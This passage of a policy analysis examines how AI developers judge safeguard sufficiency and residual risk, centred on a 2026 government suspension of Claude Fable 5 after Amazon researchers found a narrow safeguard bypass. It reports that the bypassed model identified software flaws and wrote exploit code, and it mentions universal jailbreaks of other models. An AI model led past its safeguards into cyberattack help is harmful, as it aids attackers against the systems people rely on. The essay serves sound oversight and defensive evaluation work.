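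That last worry is a good reason for the evaluators, not the developer, to control what the public report contains. Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether anything missing affected their conclusions.

So far, developers decide when outsiders test their models. OpenAI promises independent tests of a model's abilities when it thinks a release needs deeper testing and such tests are "available and feasible", while Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate". Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the law's rules on frameworks.

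ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire much deeper access, letting them see some of the same internal material as its own researchers. They will mostly study whether models behave as intended, including during training. The same kind of access could let an evaluator check how many banned users return or how many misuse cases OpenAI's investigators miss, but the first assessments focus on the models.

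### "Sufficient" safeguards and residual risk

OpenAI's Safeguards Report must assess the residual risk, but it goes to the company's own advisory group. For a model above the High level, OpenAI promises in its framework to publish information about the safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In November OpenAI again asked whether its combined protections were "sufficient". It didn't define that word numerically in either document.

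A developer that estimates 0.4 extra attacks a year can find out that it was wrong. If investigators traced three attacks to its model in the first year, the estimate would be very hard to defend, because the chance of three or more attacks would be less than 1 per cent if the estimate were right. A developer that had only called its safeguards sufficient could still call them sufficient after those three attacks.

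Two companies can also use the word for very different risks. One might expect $50 million of damage a year and the other $5 billion. With only the word to go on, a regulator who wanted to limit the total harm from all AI models couldn't add the two risks together, and a hospital wouldn't know how much to spend on security.

A single number might look more reliable than it is, but a developer can publish a range instead. Security is also a much weaker reason to withhold the estimate of total damage than to withhold the details behind it. An extortion gang could use a description of the requests that a monitor misses, but it would learn very little from an estimate that the release might add between $100 million and $2 billion of damage a year.

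## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a safeguard bypass

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it described the model's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release", Help Net Security reported. Like OpenAI when it used the word "sufficient", Anthropic gave no number. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt public access to a commercial AI model.

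### From the launch to the return

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave to a small number of Project Glasswing partners on the same day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public.

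Outside testers in a bounty programme found no universal bypass in more than 1,000 hours, according to the news site VKTR. Anthropic's own staff, private organisations, AISI and the US government also tested the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total at thousands of hours.

Amazon's researchers then found a narrow bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon apparently told Anthropic first. Amazon also took its concerns to the government on 11 June. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials.

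On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Export controls were poorly suited to the risk of misuse, because the order itself would have cut off a British hospital while leaving an American extortion gang with access. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation and advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

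On 26 June the government let some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. If a filter missed one attempt in 100 at random, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Anthropic says the few answers that might get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure covers only that technique. The new filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

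### The government's argument

The government published little about its reasons. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The main public defence came from David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, in a post on X that weekend. He presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government, so at least part of it was second-hand.

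Sacks wrote that "a highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" had found a bypass while testing Fable 5. The administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model. "Dario refused," wrote Sacks, who thought it was inconsistent for a company known for its concern about safety to call the bypass minor.

Anthropic's own warnings made this argument much stronger. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release. If the model was safe to release only because of new safeguards, a successful attack on them was a reason to reconsider the release.

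But in IBTimes UK's account of his argument, Sacks doesn't address how much of the model's dangerous ability the bypass exposed. Someone who gets one kind of answer past a filter can't necessarily get everything else it was meant to block.

### Claims from unnamed sources

Much of what outsiders know about the talks comes from anonymous sources. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* collects their claims from the Wall Street Journal, Politico, Fortune and Semafor.

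| Claim | Origin | What others have said |
|---|---|---|
| Officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily | Administration officials, in the Wall Street Journal | Sacks also wrote that the government had asked before it acted |
| Anthropic had 90 minutes to remove the model and no earlier notice of a national security threat | A source familiar with Anthropic, in Fortune | Anthropic has confirmed when the letter arrived |
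| The government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5 | A source familiar with the talks, in Politico | Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security |
| A group linked to China may already have used the bypass | A government suspicion reported by Semafor | Anthropic disputed it and said officials had never raised it |

The first two claims could both be true if officials spent a day asking for a voluntary withdrawal and then set a short deadline. Amodei reportedly argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow, so the government's concern can't have come as a complete surprise.

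If true, the suspicion about China would strengthen the government's case most, because someone would already have used the bypass outside a test. But it remains unproven, since Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company blocks access from China. This is weak reassurance, because Anthropic itself says Chinese companies have used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

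### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to bypasses. In its statement of 12 June, it said that narrow bypasses work on every safeguard in the industry and that someone will probably find universal ones too. It argued that governments "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers" if they recalled models whenever someone found a bypass.

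Evidence from other models supports the first part of this argument. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research that combined simple, public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four frontier models. Another universal bypass made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. A government that allowed no known bypass would have had to act against those models as well.

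However, Sacks described a request to fix the problem or remove the model, which is less strict than demanding a model with no weaknesses. Anthropic trained a filter for the reported technique in less than three weeks, so a duty to repair known bypasses would not necessarily halt all releases. Such a duty could still cause repeated shutdowns if developers had to withdraw a model during every repair.

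Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws that Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to find. All eight models it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that its filters block as a precaution, and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

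Anthropic's own comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not very dangerous, though Anthropic had a clear interest in the result. It doesn't show how much someone could have done with the same technique. Amazon's researchers might have stopped as soon as they had proved their point, and a hacker could have tried it on better-protected software.

The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the list of flaws. In July Anthropic divided requests about cybersecurity into four groups:

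- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
- high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits;
- low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find;
- harmless work, such as repairing known flaws.

Fable 5's filters are meant to block the first two groups, and they also block many low-risk requests as a safety margin. Most of what Amazon obtained seems to be low-risk, but a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw looks closer to high-risk. The filters may therefore have missed something they were meant to block, even if the result gave an attacker nothing new.

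Anthropic also argued that officials were judging the filter without considering its other safeguards. It had trained Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests, and it kept customers' data for 30 days so that staff could look for patterns of misuse and shut down successful attacks. But Anthropic did not say in either of its two statements about the suspension whether monitoring had flagged Amazon's tests. If monitoring had flagged them, that would be useful evidence that the other safeguards worked.

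### What each side counted

The government came closest to counting the full risk. It took the model's danger seriously, gave the developer no credit for a safeguard that someone had bypassed, and made no allowance for similar help from rival models. But officials published no estimate of the expected harm, so their position was more like the rules for nuclear facilities, which base the required protection on the possible danger.

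Anthropic relied mainly on marginal risk. It compared Amazon's results with what other models could do, and claimed that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". Like other comparisons with recent models, this doesn't establish whether the existing risk is acceptable. Anthropic's argument about layers, however, would also belong in a full count of the risks.

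Neither side argued that only users should be held responsible for misuse. The government acted against the developer, and Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. Anthropic objected that the order had not followed a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The worked calculation shows why the disagreement about uplift mattered. Suppose Fable 5 had matched the calculation's illustrative figures and stayed online for the 18 days the order was in force. About 49 serious attackers would have tried to use it. If the safeguards had held as expected, the added harm would have been about $20 million. If all 49 had known a bypass that gave them the model's full help, and monitoring had still stopped 60 per cent of them, the added harm would have been about $390 million. If the bypass gave them only what they could get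 from another model, it would have added almost no harm.

A full comparison would also include the harm caused by the suspension. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, noted that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had already been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, warned that when other people control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Three days is a short time to become dependent on a model, so a similar order after a year could do much more damage.

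### What the launch assessment had said about bypasses

Anthropic had told users at launch that it probably could not prevent every bypass, and it had prepared for some by keeping data and using several layers of protection. Its claim about 1,000 hours of testing concerned universal bypasses, so Amazon's narrow bypass did not contradict it.

Anthropic had predicted bypasses, but when it summarised its launch position on 12 June, it did not estimate how many narrow bypasses people would find, how long each would stay open or how much harm they might do in the meantime. It also did not say what kind of bypass would make it withdraw the model, so the government had no threshold against which to judge this one.

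Anthropic repaired the filter within a month, the time limit that the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper sets itself. If Anthropic had published a similar deadline and a risk limit at launch, the two sides could have argued about whether the risk had come close to that limit.

### Criticism of both sides

Techzine, a European technology publication, agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was minor and called the American response outsized, though it admitted knowing little about the details. It contrasted the EU's general rules with Washington's intervention in a single case. By 15 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine, cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban. The Cato Institute's complaint about unexplained executive decisions also closely fits this case.

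It isn't clear whether the government's technical experts examined the bypass before the order. The Commerce Department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. IBTimes UK and Financial Express describe the role of senior political officials, but neither mentions CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, the experts thought highly of the safeguards whose bypass had led their department to restrict the model, though safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that needs repair.

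*Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, an article in the Ukrainian publication Компьютерное Обозрение that relays Politico's reporting, says the US government and Anthropic agreed during their talks that the government lacked clear tools for judging such incidents. This suggests that officials had the power to restrict a model before they had a settled way to decide when a bypass justified it.

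Amazon's role also drew criticism. Amazon has committed $13 billion to Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but also competes with it for business customers. Anthropic has not publicly accused Amazon of acting in bad faith. The Pentagon had already named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Neither Amazon's conflicting interests nor the government's earlier dispute with Anthropic proves a hidden motive, but both are reasons to want decisions based on published tests.

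Critics can fairly ask whether Anthropic launched Fable 5 too soon. Less than three months before the public release, Anthropic considered no safeguards sufficient, and Amazon's researchers found their bypass within about two days of the launch. Anthropic transferred staff to double the team working on the safeguards, but only in the final month. It also chose not to wait for a more precise biology filter.

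However, the evidence that Anthropic rushed the launch is mixed. The unfinished biology filter blocked too much, so it mainly hindered legitimate users. The model also underwent thousands of hours of testing, including tests by two governments, which is more than many models have received. Whenever Anthropic released the model, someone was likely to find a narrow bypass soon afterward, because a public release lets far more people look for one.

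Techzine was equally critical of Anthropic's descriptions of its own technology, arguing that the company had stirred up fear of its models and that this had backfired when officials took the warnings literally. A developer that calls a model exceptionally dangerous in April will have trouble persuading a government in June that a successful attack on its safeguards is unimportant.

The suspension did not stop frontier releases. Techzine reports that OpenAI, apparently worried by the case, chose a staggered release for GPT-5.6. OpenAI began releasing the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September. The industry-wide halt that Anthropic feared has not happened, but the government has not set out a standard that would rule one out.

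### Early access and the severity scale

When it announced the return of Fable 5, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials will be able to test each model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about serious bypasses, share its threat reports before publication and provide computing power for joint research. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that Anthropic wants binding rules for all frontier developers, but these promises are voluntary.

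Earlier access might reveal more weaknesses, but it alone would not have prevented this dispute. The US government and AISI had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, but they had no agreement with the developer about which later discoveries would justify withdrawing the model.

A common way to grade bypasses could help, and on 30 June Anthropic said it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the draft is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report bypasses and announced a team to watch the reporting channels day and night.

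In July, Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors judge how much a bypass adds to existing tools by considering whether it helps experts or only novices, and how many of the resulting answers are usable. An attacker gains less if they need an expert to separate good answers from bad ones.

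Amazon's bypass would probably score zero on this scale, because Anthropic found in tests that the bypass added nothing to what weaker models could already do. Anthropic would let assessors raise the score if, for example, a bypass revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software or had no quick remedy. But Anthropic described the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed as minor and already known.

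The result depends on a rule that one party to the dispute helped write. Techzine expresses concern that large developers could use such rules to entrench themselves, and doubt that Chinese companies would follow them. Besides the severity score, a release assessment needs an estimate of how many attackers will use the bypass before the developer fixes it.

Other measures could supply part of that estimate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend on a reliable bypass. An assessor could use that cost to judge how many groups could afford to attack a model, which they couldn't do knowing only that a bypass exists.

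The Frontier Model Forum has since published its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, called it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member of the forum, had helped develop it. OpenAI, which was not among the partners Anthropic named in June, is also a founding member.

The forum's assessors score a bypass from zero to three on each of four factors, which closely match those in Anthropic's draft, and combine the scores into a rating from low to critical. The score for the ability that a bypass adds sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rating, and it reaches three only if the bypassed model performs about as well as one without safeguards. A score of zero means that ordinary security procedures should handle the problem.

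The framework also has a rising baseline, like Anthropic's draft. The forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime.
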